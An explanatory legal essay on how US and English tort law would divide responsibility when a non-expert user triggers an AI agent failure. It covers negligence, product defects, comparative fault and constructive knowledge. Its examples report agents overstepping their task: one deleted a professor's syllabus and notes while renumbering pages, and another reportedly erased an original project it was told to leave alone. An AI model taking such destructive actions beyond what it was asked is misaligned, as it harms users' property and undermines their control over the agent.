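# How responsibility is assigned when a non-expert user triggers an AI agent failure

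## The parties to an agent failure and the claims between them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as files, browsers, email or payments. Agents sometimes delete the wrong files, pay the wrong person or commit their users to unwanted contracts. The loss may fall on the person who gave the instruction, the business that offered the agent, the company that built it, or an outsider who never used it. In the United States, the rules for dividing such losses come mainly from tort law, which determines when one person must compensate another for harm. Judges developed those rules in cases about products such as cars, drugs and power tools. Courts have rarely applied the rules to AI, and the best-known ruling concerned a chatbot, so most conclusions about liability for agents are drawn by analogy.

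In November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. According to his post on X, reproduced in the Polish magazine PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), "Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus."

The Chinese portal Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) has the fullest account. Claude found one wrong page reference and did not edit the notes, but it deleted the final fall 2026 syllabus and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. Claude told Baude about the deletion before he had noticed anything missing, and asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. He recovered everything through Dropbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude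 AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026), he published the story as a public service announcement.

Outsiders don't know exactly what went wrong. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that neither the Claude model nor the interface is public. The cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions broader than anyone intended. Each would be a different mistake, possibly made by different people.

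Baude had little to sue over because he got his files back. If Dropbox had held no copy, he might have had to rebuild a year of teaching material from memory and old printouts.

### Who is involved, and what "triggering" means

A chatbot returns text, but the model inside an agent also produces tool calls, which are structured requests to open, change or delete something. Another program carries out each call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The user may type one sentence and set off dozens of these steps without seeing any of them.

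What the agent can reach depends heavily on how its makers build it. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic described two designs for Cowork, the company's file-handling agent, in a post reproduced in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026). The older version ran its tools in a virtual machine (a simulated, sealed-off computer) on the user's own device, and that machine held only the data the user had explicitly added to the session. The newer version runs the virtual machine in the cloud, and the desktop app handles access to files on the device. Whether Baude was using Cowork is unknown, but a person who types a request into either version has no part in choosing between the two designs.

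People without technical training now come across agents in the same window they use to chat with AI. Anthropic put Cowork inside Claude's chat interface in September 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface*). OpenAI began rolling out autonomous agents in ChatGPT at the start of October.

Four parties matter for the law:

- The **user** gives the agent its task. A non-expert user has no technical training and does not perform the task as a professional. Baude's expertise is in constitutional law, which is no help in predicting what a program will do to a folder.
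- The **deployer** is the business that puts the agent into a product or service and offers it to users.
- The **developer** is the company that builds the AI model or the agent.
- The **injured third party** is anyone else whom the agent harms.

One company can fill two of these roles. If Baude used Anthropic's own app, Anthropic was both developer and deployer. If his university had licensed the model and built its own assistant for staff, the university would be the deployer. After an accident, each would have reason to blame the other, because the university would have chosen the permissions and Anthropic would have trained the model.

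Claude is not one of the parties, because a claimant can sue only a human being or a legal person such as a company, and an AI system is neither. A Tom's Hardware headline quotes a message in which Claude attributed the deletion to "my own carelessness". In law, carelessness is a failing of a person or an organisation, so the message would not win the case, and Baude would still have to show what Anthropic did wrong.

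A user who triggers a failure is a cause of it. Baude's request for new page numbers was a cause of the loss in the simplest sense, because Claude would not have deleted the syllabus without it. But the request was not necessarily a fault. A customer who takes a coat to a dry cleaner that ruins it is also a cause of the damage, and no one thinks the customer careless. Fault also requires a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed and guarded against.

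A user can take precautions and still lose files. Cross recounts an unverified report from September 2026 in which a programmer told a Claude agent to modify only a test copy of a project and leave the original alone. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds because a Windows directory junction, which makes one folder appear inside another, led it into the original. The user's instruction was also a cause of the loss, but its wording does not seem careless.

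The user can also be either the claimant or a defendant. If the lost notes are Baude's own, he is the claimant, and Anthropic would argue in its defence that he should have kept backups or stayed at his desk. Anthropic would have to prove this, and in most states a jury that agreed would reduce his award by his share of the fault. If the folder was shared and Claude also deleted a colleague's book manuscript, the colleague could sue Baude, Anthropic or both. Against Baude, the colleague would have to prove that he had a duty to protect the manuscript and failed to meet it. If he were found at fault, Baude could have to pay for the colleague's loss, even though his request and his lunch were the same as in the first case.

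### Negligence

Negligence is the ordinary claim for harm that carelessness causes. The claimant has to prove four elements.

**Duty** means that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. Courts usually start by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, and a company that sells a file-editing tool can foresee that a faulty one will damage people's files. The claim can still fail if the loss is purely financial, because courts are much less willing to recognise a duty to avoid that kind of loss than a duty to avoid injury or property damage.

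**Breach** means that the defendant did less than a reasonable person, or a reasonable company, would have done. Judge Learned Hand put the idea into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Take some invented figures. If one user in 10,000 loses work worth $5,000, the expected loss is 50 cents per user. A company that could have sent deleted files to a recoverable folder for less than 50 cents per user, and did not, has probably been careless. Cross lists several precautions of this kind, among them write access limited to the files the task needs, and backups beyond the agent's reach. Courts seldom do the sum with real numbers, and for agents no one outside the companies has a good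 estimate of P.

**Causation** has a factual part and a legal part. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it was the kind of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. The unknowns in the Baude incident would weaken his case here. If overly broad permissions caused the deletion, his case against whoever set them is fairly direct. If the model misread the task, he has to find a decision in its training or testing that a reasonable developer would have made differently. The evidence for that is on the company's servers, and he would need a court's help to get it.

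**Damage** is the loss itself. Because Baude's files were restored, his loss was perhaps an unpleasant afternoon. Even if the files had been gone for good, he might have received little, because the law limits compensation for lost data and money.

### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

American law offers a second route, strict product liability, which depends less on how the company behaved. A business that sells a defective product must pay for the injury or property damage the defect causes, even if it took every care. The claimant still has to prove the defect. The rule applies to everyone who sells the product commercially, so a deployer can be liable for a flaw the developer introduced. It does not apply to an ordinary user, who sells nothing, so a third party who wants to recover from the user has to rely on negligence or some other theory.

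The American Law Institute is a body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow its summaries of the law. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sorts product defects into three kinds.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The category fits software badly because every copy is the same. A claimant might argue that one disastrous run among thousands of good ones is like the cracked bottle. The developer would answer that every user runs the same model and that variation between runs is part of how it works, so the complaint is about its design.

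A product has a *design defect* when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design leaves the product not reasonably safe. This is the natural claim for Baude, who would say that an agent built for office work should not be able to permanently delete a folder of documents while correcting page numbers.

A product has a *warning defect* when it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. The user would argue that Anthropic should have told him, in terms he could act on, that asking the agent to edit some files could lead to the loss of others.

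The definitions of design and warning defects both include reasonableness, so in states that follow this Restatement the "strict" claim can closely resemble negligence. It still has an advantage for someone in Baude's position because the dispute is about the product and what it could have been. He could still win even if he failed to show that Anthropic's engineers were careless.

### Whether AI software is a product

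This helps a claimant only if an agent is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and extends the term to other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. It excludes services. Software does not fit clearly into either category, and courts have also been unwilling to impose strict liability for information.

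In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but said in passing that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring tool judges used to help decide whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The court saw the tool as closer to guidance than to goods.

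The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. England still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "any goods or electricity", so it is uncertain whether downloaded software counts as a product there.

The leading American decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for conversation with AI characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He became dependent on it and took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She argued, among other things, that the makers had designed the chatbots to seem human. *Litigation Case Study*, by the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, describes this as the app's most prominent feature. Character Technologies replied, among other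 things, that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out this defence.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in central Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she found that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

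She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component, its language model technology, and helped build it into the finished app. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats the decision as a sign that existing doctrines can extend to AI without new ones. The component theory may matter more for agents than for chatbots, since a deployer often builds its agent on another company's model.

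The order decided less than some commentary suggests. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so no one had yet proved that the app was defective or that a defect caused the death. Judge Conway was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE, on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, calls her treatment of the First Amendment cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought early wins like this one might either give claimants false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to extinguish the AI industry.

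The Garcia case will not resolve this question. Court filings from January 2026 disclosed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. With no trial or appeal, the case leaves only one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts may follow or ignore. Newer suits may take the question further. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted thirteen complaints against the company in one week of October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

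Setzer's mother alleged that Character.AI, a chatbot, harmed him through conversation, and the hard part of the ruling was separating the app's design from the words it produced. The developer of an agent that deleted a syllabus would have a weaker speech defence, because the deletion is not an idea or an expression. It would have a stronger argument that it supplies a service, for which the claimant must prove negligence, since an agent that renumbers pages is doing a job for someone, much as a human assistant would. A claimant could partly answer this with *Garcia*, in which Judge Conway looked at where the alleged defect lay. If Baude's complaint is that the software could erase files it did not need to touch, the alleged defect is in the tool.

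## When a user's own carelessness reduces a claim

If Anthropic proved that Baude was careless not to keep a backup, courts in most American states would only reduce his award. In a few states, his carelessness could bar his claim, as it once would have almost everywhere.

### From a total bar to a percentage

Lawyers usually trace the old rule to *Butterfield v. Forrester*, an English case of 1809. Forrester was repairing his house and had put a pole across part of a public road. Butterfield left a pub at dusk, rode fast into the pole and fell with his horse. A witness said the pole was still visible from a hundred yards away. Lord Ellenborough reasoned that one person's fault does not excuse another from taking ordinary care for himself, so Butterfield recovered nothing.

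Under this doctrine of contributory negligence, any carelessness by the injured person that helped cause the harm defeated the claim, even if the defendant had been far more careless. English judges soon made an exception. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), the owner of a donkey had tied its front legs together and left it on the highway, where a wagon ran it over. He won because the driver could still have avoided the animal. Lawyers call this exception "last clear chance". It allowed some careless claimants to win, but the defendant then bore the whole loss because judges had no way to split it.

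In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court of California abandoned the rule that a plaintiff's own negligence bars her from recovering damages. Nga Li had turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic, and a taxi going too fast drove through a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li got nothing. The Supreme Court held that her carelessness should only reduce her damages, in proportion to her share of the fault.

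The court thought it unfair to put the whole loss on one of two careless people. It also noted that juries often ignored the old rule and awarded a careless claimant a smaller sum, which made results inconsistent. The defendants argued that only the legislature could change a rule it had written into the Civil Code in 1872. The court disagreed, concluding from the code's history that its drafters had left courts free to develop the law. By then 25 states had made the change by statute, and Florida's highest court had made it by judicial decision.

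Parliament had changed the English rule thirty years earlier with the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945. Under that Act, a court reduces the damages by whatever it thinks "just and equitable" given the claimant's share of responsibility. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 extends this to defective products by treating the defect as if it were the producer's fault.

### What the user recovers

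The basic formula is

R = L × (1 − u)

where R is the recovery, L the loss and u the user's share of the fault, written as a fraction. Suppose Dropbox had held no copy of Baude's files and rebuilding them would cost $30,000. If the jury put 40 percent of the fault on him, he would recover $30,000 × 0.6, or $18,000.

American states have different rules on how careless a claimant can be before the formula no longer applies. The table shows the result of each rule for the same $30,000 loss.

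| Rule | Examples | User 40% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | California, New York | $18,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Cut-off at 51 percent | Texas, Illinois | $18,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Cut-off at 50 percent | Georgia, Colorado | $18,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total bar | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia | $0 | $0 | $0 |

About half the states use the 51 percent cut-off, which bars a claimant from recovering anything if his share of the fault exceeds half. Roughly ten use the 50 percent cut-off, and another ten have no cut-off. The District of Columbia still bars most claims if the claimant was at all careless, and South Dakota lets a careless claimant recover only if his negligence was slight compared with the defendant's. The 1945 Act has no cut-off, so an English court would reach the same figures as a Californian one.

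Supporters of a cut-off think a person more at fault should not collect from a person less at fault. The Supreme Court of California rejected cut-offs in *Li* because a tiny difference in blame can decide the whole case. It quoted the torts scholar William Prosser's example of a claimant who is 49 percent at fault and recovers 51 percent of his damages, while one who is 50 percent at fault recovers nothing. Wisconsin's cut-off had also led to many appeals over whether the two sides' negligence was exactly equal. Legislatures have recently moved toward cut-offs. Florida, whose earlier example California had followed, adopted a 51 percent cut-off for most negligence cases in 2023, and Louisiana did the same from January 2026.

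The calculation is harder when the developer and the deployer are different organizations. In *AI Tort Liability*, the retired judge Brian MacKenzie (2025) argues that ordinary comparative-fault rules can divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. A jury might assign 40 percent of the fault to Baude, 35 percent to the developer and 25 percent to his university. Most states with a cut-off would compare his 40 percent with the defendants' combined 60 percent, so he would recover $18,000. In a negligence case, Wisconsin would compare his share with each defendant's separately, and he would recover nothing because his share is larger than either of theirs.

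A defendant therefore has reasons to bring other people's fault into the case. In a Texas lawsuit over an allegedly defective Honda, the company asked for a reduction to reflect the responsibility of the injured woman, the defendants who had settled and another driver, according to an opinion on the Texas Courts website. A developer might similarly point to both the user and the deployer.

California gives the claimant some protection. In a 1978 case about several defendants (20 Cal.3d 578), its Supreme Court called the old bar on recovery by careless claimants "harsh and much criticized". It also kept each defendant liable for the claimant's whole recoverable loss, with a right to seek contribution from the others. That rule still applies there to financial losses, so Baude could collect the full $18,000 from whichever company could pay.

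Juries set the percentages by judgment, with no scale for measuring them. Under the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment (2000), juries should consider how aware each party was of the risk and how closely each party's conduct was connected to the harm. Two juries could hear the same evidence about Baude's backups, and one could assign him 10 percent and the other 40 percent. In a state with a cut-off, a finding of 55 percent instead of 45 percent would cost him $16,500.

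### How the defence entered strict product liability

Comparative fault originally compared one person's negligence with another's. Strict liability does not depend on the seller's negligence, so courts had to decide whether a user's carelessness mattered in those cases.

Most states based their strict liability rules on section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an earlier American Law Institute summary. Under comment n to that section, the seller has no defence if the user merely failed to discover a defect or to guard against the possibility that one existed. But a user who discovers the defect, understands the danger and unreasonably continues to use the product recovers nothing. The comment does not clearly address users who knew nothing of the defect but were careless in some other way, such as by driving drunk in a car with a faulty door.

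*Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978), a Supreme Court of California case, arose from the death of Kirk Daly, a 36-year-old lawyer. His Opel hit a metal divider on a Los Angeles freeway at between 50 and 70 miles an hour, the door flew open, and he was thrown out and killed. Both sides agreed that his injuries would probably have been fairly minor if he had stayed in the car. His family blamed an exposed push button on the door latch. General Motors produced evidence that Daly was drunk and had neither fastened his seat belt nor locked the door, although the owner's manual recommended both.

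The court extended comparative fault to strict liability. The judges thought juries could compare a person's carelessness with a product's defect, despite critics' objection that no sensible comparison was possible. They accepted that the two concepts differ, but under maritime law juries had for decades reduced awards to careless sailors who sued over an unseaworthy ship, a claim that also required no proof of the owner's fault.

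The court was also not persuaded that manufacturers would take less care, because a manufacturer would still pay for its share of the harm and could not count on its next victim being careless. The old rule gave manufacturers a worse incentive. A user who knew of a danger recovered nothing, so a manufacturer could benefit from making a defect so obvious that the user must have noticed it. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented and regarded the decision as a retreat from the consumer protection the court had pioneered.

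Daly's family nevertheless won a new trial. Comparative fault had not been an issue at the first trial, and the jury might have thought that his drinking and unfastened seat belt defeated the claim completely, whereas under the new approach they could only reduce it.

The Institute's later *Restatement (Third)* dropped comment n. Under section 17, any failure by a claimant to meet the ordinary standard of care reduces the award. But when a user did not notice a defect, comment d requires the defendant to produce evidence that this failure was unreasonable, and a buyer generally has "no reason to expect that a new product contains a defect". A company that sold Baude a faulty agent could not reduce his award just by proving that he missed the fault.

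Not all states follow this approach. Maryland, which keeps the total bar for negligence claims, does not apply it to strict liability claims, so a careless user who would lose a negligence claim there may still recover by suing over a defect. North Carolina has no strict product liability in tort, and its product liability statute preserves contributory negligence as a complete defence.

### Failing to find a defect and other carelessness

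The most useful case for AI agents is *General Motors Corporation v. A.J. Sanchez* (reproduced on FindLaw). In 1999, the Supreme Court of Texas had to decide whether a man killed by his own pickup truck had merely failed to guard against its defect.

In March 1993, Lee Sanchez Jr. drove his 1990 Chevrolet pickup into a corral to feed cattle and got out to close the gate. The truck rolled backwards and pinned him against the gate, killing him. Nobody saw the accident. His family believed he thought he had shifted into Park but had left the gear lever balanced between Park and Reverse, where neither gear is engaged and the truck seems parked until the lever slips.

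The family's expert, Simon Tamny, put the lever of Sanchez's truck in the in-between position six times, and it slipped into Reverse every time. He slapped the steering wheel in four of the tests, revved the engine in another and did nothing in the last. Every transmission can end up between gears, but Tamny said that forces inside this one pushed the lever towards Reverse. He proposed several changes to the parts that hold the lever in place. Drivers could still have missed Park, but he said the truck would not then have slipped into a powered gear.

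The jury found the transmission defective, General Motors negligent, its warning inadequate, and Sanchez 50 percent responsible. The trial judge disregarded the finding about Sanchez and awarded the family $8.5 million, including punitive damages. On appeal, General Motors argued that a 1987 Texas statute required damages to be reduced for any carelessness by the claimant. The family argued that Sanchez had only failed to guard against a defect.

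The court accepted part of each argument. It held that consumers have no duty to discover or guard against defects, since having to be constantly alert for them would take away the benefit of strict liability. The 1987 statute did not create such a duty. But any other careless conduct counts against the claimant, even if he knew nothing about the defect.

Sanchez's carelessness was the kind that reduces a claim. The owner's manual told drivers to set the parking brake, put the lever fully in Park, turn off the engine, remove the key and check that Park had engaged. The family's own experts agreed that he had done none of these things and that any one of them would have saved him. An unattended truck can roll away for many reasons, including an ordinary driver mistake, so a careful driver secures it whether or not the transmission is sound. The court cut the family's compensation in half and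 struck out the punitive damages.

The distinction is not entirely clear, because checking that the lever is really in Park is both a sensible habit for any driver and the way to guard against this defect. The court admitted "some tension" between its decision and an earlier Texas case, *Keen v. Ashot Ashkelon* (1988), where the judges treated everything short of knowingly taking a risk as a failure to guard against a defect. Still, the court's decision suggests a workable test, which is whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution even if the product worked properly.

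The court also relied on the fact that Sanchez was driving. The state licenses drivers and imposes special duties on them, so they owe more care than people using lawn mowers or kitchen appliances. Asking an agent to renumber pages requires no license, so a user could argue that *Sanchez* sets a higher standard than a court should apply to him. The developer would answer that every consumer must still act reasonably.

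### Misuse and assumption of risk

Companies often raise misuse as a defence alongside carelessness. In *Daly* the Supreme Court of California repeated the established rule that a manufacturer is not responsible for injuries from an unforeseeable use. If someone bypassed an office agent's restrictions, connected it to a greenhouse's heating controls and lost the plants to frost, the developer might argue that it had no reason to design for that use. But a seller must allow for foreseeable misuse, which includes many things that the instructions forbid.

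Whether carelessness counts as misuse can decide the case. An Oklahoma court held in *Kirkland v. General Motors* (1974) that driving while drunk was a misuse of the car and barred recovery. California judges refused to let manufacturers call an unfastened seat belt misuse, because that would have restored the complete bar to recovery. Texas had already begun to reduce recovery for misuse by a percentage. A developer that called a vague request "misuse" would face the same objection as the car makers, since people predictably give vague requests to a product that accepts ordinary language.

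To establish assumption of risk, the company must show that the user actually understood the specific danger and chose to face it. Suppose a user knows that an agent has already deleted the wrong folder twice, but still gives it the only copy of his accounts. The company would have a much stronger argument against him than against Baude, whose general awareness that computers make mistakes would not be enough.

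In *Li*, the Supreme Court of California merged assumption of risk into comparative fault where the claimant had unreasonably faced a known risk, so in California the user with the accounts would lose only a percentage of the damages. The court did not extend this to claimants who agree to release the defendant from its duty of care. Some states still treat assumption of risk as a complete defence.

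### OpenAI's misuse defence in Raine

OpenAI has used several of these arguments in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI filed its answer that November. According to Carrier Management, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the teenager's death and said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed any harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of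 ChatGPT". The company also relied on its terms of use. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that these terms require users to obey policies against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

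A company's answer to a lawsuit lists the defences it wants to keep available, and OpenAI will have to prove the ones it relies on. The words "in whole or in part" cover both a complete defence and a reduction in the claim. The claim that the use was unforeseeable looks the hardest to sustain, because a company that writes a policy against a particular use has evidently thought of it. The breach of terms might still support an argument that the user was partly at fault, but a court would have to consider his age. American courts usually judge a minor by the care expected of a young person of similar age and experience.

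The case has not reached trial, and the court has yet to rule on the misuse defence. Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI, to be managed by one judge, in the Superior Court of California's February order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until that judge was in place. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

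Even a ruling for OpenAI might do little to help the developer of an agent that deletes files. OpenAI says Adam used ChatGPT for a purpose it had prohibited, but Baude asked for new page numbers, the sort of job companies advertise agents for.

### Four kinds of carelessness with an agent

Courts have not yet decided how much of the blame for an agent's mistake belongs to its user. MacKenzie thinks a user may be negligent if he relies on AI for work that needs professional judgment despite warnings or known limitations. That covers someone who lets an agent draft his will, but the distinction in *Sanchez* is a better guide for everyday office tasks.

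Suppose a user gives an agent a vague instruction to "tidy up" a folder, and it permanently deletes his tax records. Developers sell agents on the promise that they can work out what people mean, so an absurd reading of a request is a defect. Under *Sanchez*, the user has no duty to guard against it by wording every request defensively. But if the request was wrong and the agent understood it correctly, there may be no defect. For example, the user might ask it to delete everything from 2023, forgetting that this includes his tax records. Baude's request was neither vague nor wrong, so the argument that the instruction was at fault would hardly apply to him.

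**A missing backup** is probably the developer's best argument. Laptops break or get stolen, so a careful person backs up valuable work even if he never uses an agent. A backup thus resembles the parking brake in *Sanchez*. It also resembles the seat belt in *Daly*, because it would have reduced the loss without preventing the accident. Many states have statutes that restrict seat belt evidence in car crash cases, but those statutes do not cover computer files.

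The developer would have to show what a backup would have saved. If the agent could also reach the backup drive and would have erased it, the user's failure to make a backup caused none of the loss. Suppose a weekly backup would have saved $27,000 of Baude's $30,000, and the other $3,000 was for work he had done since the last backup. The Institute's restatement on apportionment recommends dividing a loss by its causes before assigning percentages. If the jury assigned Baude 40 percent of the fault for the $27,000, he would recover $16,200 of it plus the full $3,000, or $19,200. Applying the 40 percent to the whole loss would reduce his recovery by $1,200, to $18,000.

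**Broad file access.** A user might give an agent his entire drive for a task that needs one folder. This case is harder to judge than the backup, because wide access does no harm if the agent works properly, and limiting it looks like a precaution against a defect. The developer could reply that people ordinarily limit what they hand over even to someone they trust, just as a homeowner doesn't give a plumber the key to the safe. That comparison works only if the user had a real choice and understood it. If the app asked for the whole drive by default, or couldn't do the job without it, the developer or deployer chose the level of access. The programmer in Cross's report did try to limit access by confining his agent to a test copy, but it reportedly reached the original anyway.

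A user who sees files disappearing and lets the agent continue has done more than fail to discover a defect. Comment n did not protect such a user, and most states would now reduce his award. In a state that keeps assumption of risk as a complete defence, he might recover nothing for the later losses. He should still be compensated for files that were gone before he could react. If he lost $10,000 worth of files before he could react and another $20,000 worth after he let the agent continue, a California jury that put 60 percent of the fault for the later loss on him would leave him with $10,000 for the first loss and $8,000 for the second.

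The company would have to prove that the user noticed the error, or that a reasonable person would have. A line in a fast-moving activity log is weak evidence of either. Baude learned of the deletion when Claude told him about it, so he did not ignore an error.

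## What an ordinary user should have known

Most people who lose files to an agent did not know it was about to delete them. To reduce the damages such a user receives, the company has to prove that he should have known about the risk and acted on it. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, which means the law treats a person as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in his position would have known it.

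### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what a person knew. A company might prove it with an email, a support ticket or an earlier accident. Constructive knowledge is what a court concludes, from the circumstances, that a person should have known, so a user can have it even if he truthfully says he knew nothing.

Two Massachusetts cases about banana peels show how courts reach that conclusion. In *Goddard v. Boston & Maine Railroad* (1901), a passenger who slipped on a peel on a station platform lost because someone else might have dropped it only a minute earlier. In *Anjou v. Boston Elevated Railway* (1911), the peel was dry, black, gritty and trodden flat. The court concluded that it had lain there long enough for the railway's employees to find and remove it. Neither passenger had to prove that an employee had seen the peel.

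The railway had to look for peels because it owed its passengers a reasonably safe platform. A passenger has no such duty and only has to act sensibly on what he sees. Section 12 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* draws this distinction. A person has "reason to know" a fact if a reasonable person would infer it from the information he already has. He "should know" it if a reasonable person would have found it out while carrying out a duty to someone else. Only the second phrase implies a duty to investigate, but lawyers often use "should have known" for both.

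A person who had read every settings menu and activity log would know far more about an agent than one who had only typed a request. To charge Baude with knowing what was in a menu he never opened, Anthropic would have to show that a reasonable person would have opened it. Ordinary care sometimes includes looking, as when crossing a road, but the Supreme Court of Texas held in *Sanchez* that consumers have no duty to inspect a product for defects.

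### The reasonable person

The standard is objective, which means that courts do not lower it to match a particular person's abilities. The usual authority is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case. Menlove had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay ignited and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The judges refused to apply a standard that would vary from person to person, and asked what a man of ordinary prudence would have done.

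Inexperience alone doesn't lower the standard of care. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal expected a learner on her third driving lesson to drive as well as a competent, qualified driver. By the same reasoning, someone using an agent for the first time could not excuse an obviously reckless instruction by saying he was new to it.

An amateur does not have to perform like a professional. In *Wells v. Cooper* (1958), a householder had fitted a handle to his back door, and it came off in the hand of a visitor, who fell and was injured. The Court of Appeal judged the householder by what a reasonably competent carpenter would have done with a small household job of this kind, not by what a professional would have owed a paying customer, and the householder won.

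Skill, on the other hand, raises the standard. Under the American Law Institute's later restatement on physical harm, a court considers a person's above-average skill or knowledge among the circumstances. The programmer in Cross's report, whose agent escaped from a test copy through a directory junction, might reasonably be expected to know what a directory junction is, but Baude would not. If Baude had asked Claude to summarise a Supreme Court decision and then taught from a wrong summary, his expertise would count against him, because a professor of constitutional law is well placed to spot that mistake.

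The law holds everyone to the same level of good sense, but applies that standard to the information available to the user. A reasonable user will notice a strange name if the app lists each file it is about to change, but not if it shows only a spinning icon. The developer therefore controls much of what a user can be expected to know, which makes it awkward for the developer to blame the user for not knowing.

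A reasonable person also knows what is common knowledge at the time. Many people have heard that chatbots invent things, but far fewer are likely to know that an agent working on one document can erase another, since the big companies only recently added agents to their chat apps.

### The UK legal statement

English lawyers have tried to work out how these rules apply to AI without waiting for court cases. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led group of lawyers and academics, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. It published its final legal statement on AI in July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the draft had not considered contributory negligence, which the drafters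 added after a public consultation.

There is "no reason in principle" why the defence of contributory negligence cannot apply to harm caused by AI, according to a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The passage describes the defence as particularly suitable where the injured person was using AI commercially. Its examples are a user who does not follow a system's instructions and warnings, and one who fails to step in when errors first appear. The reduction in damages would depend on how serious the user's fault was and how much it contributed to the harm. As under the 1945 Act generally, it could never defeat the claim entirely.

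The drafters also give an example, which Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes. An AI system plans a driving route across soft, tidal sands. A non-commercial user, "knowing of the likely hazard", follows it anyway and gets stuck. The drafters think a court should reduce his claim for the cost of recovering the vehicle.

This is an easy case because the driver had actual knowledge. Suppose instead that he was driving in the dark and the app showed the crossing as an ordinary road. The company would have to argue that a warning sign or the feel of the sand under the wheels would have alerted a reasonable driver. The example does not settle how strong those clues would have to be.

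The sentence that introduces the example is broader. Under it, contributory negligence would be appropriate where a user relies on AI output although "it is obvious that the consequences of an AI error will be serious". Read literally, this could cover anyone who lets an agent work on something important. But the size of a possible loss is only the L in Judge Hand's formula. A user may know that losing his accounts would be a disaster and still have no reason to think that sorting them by date could delete them. The driver knew that the sands were dangerous and that the route crossed them, so the example supports a narrower reading.

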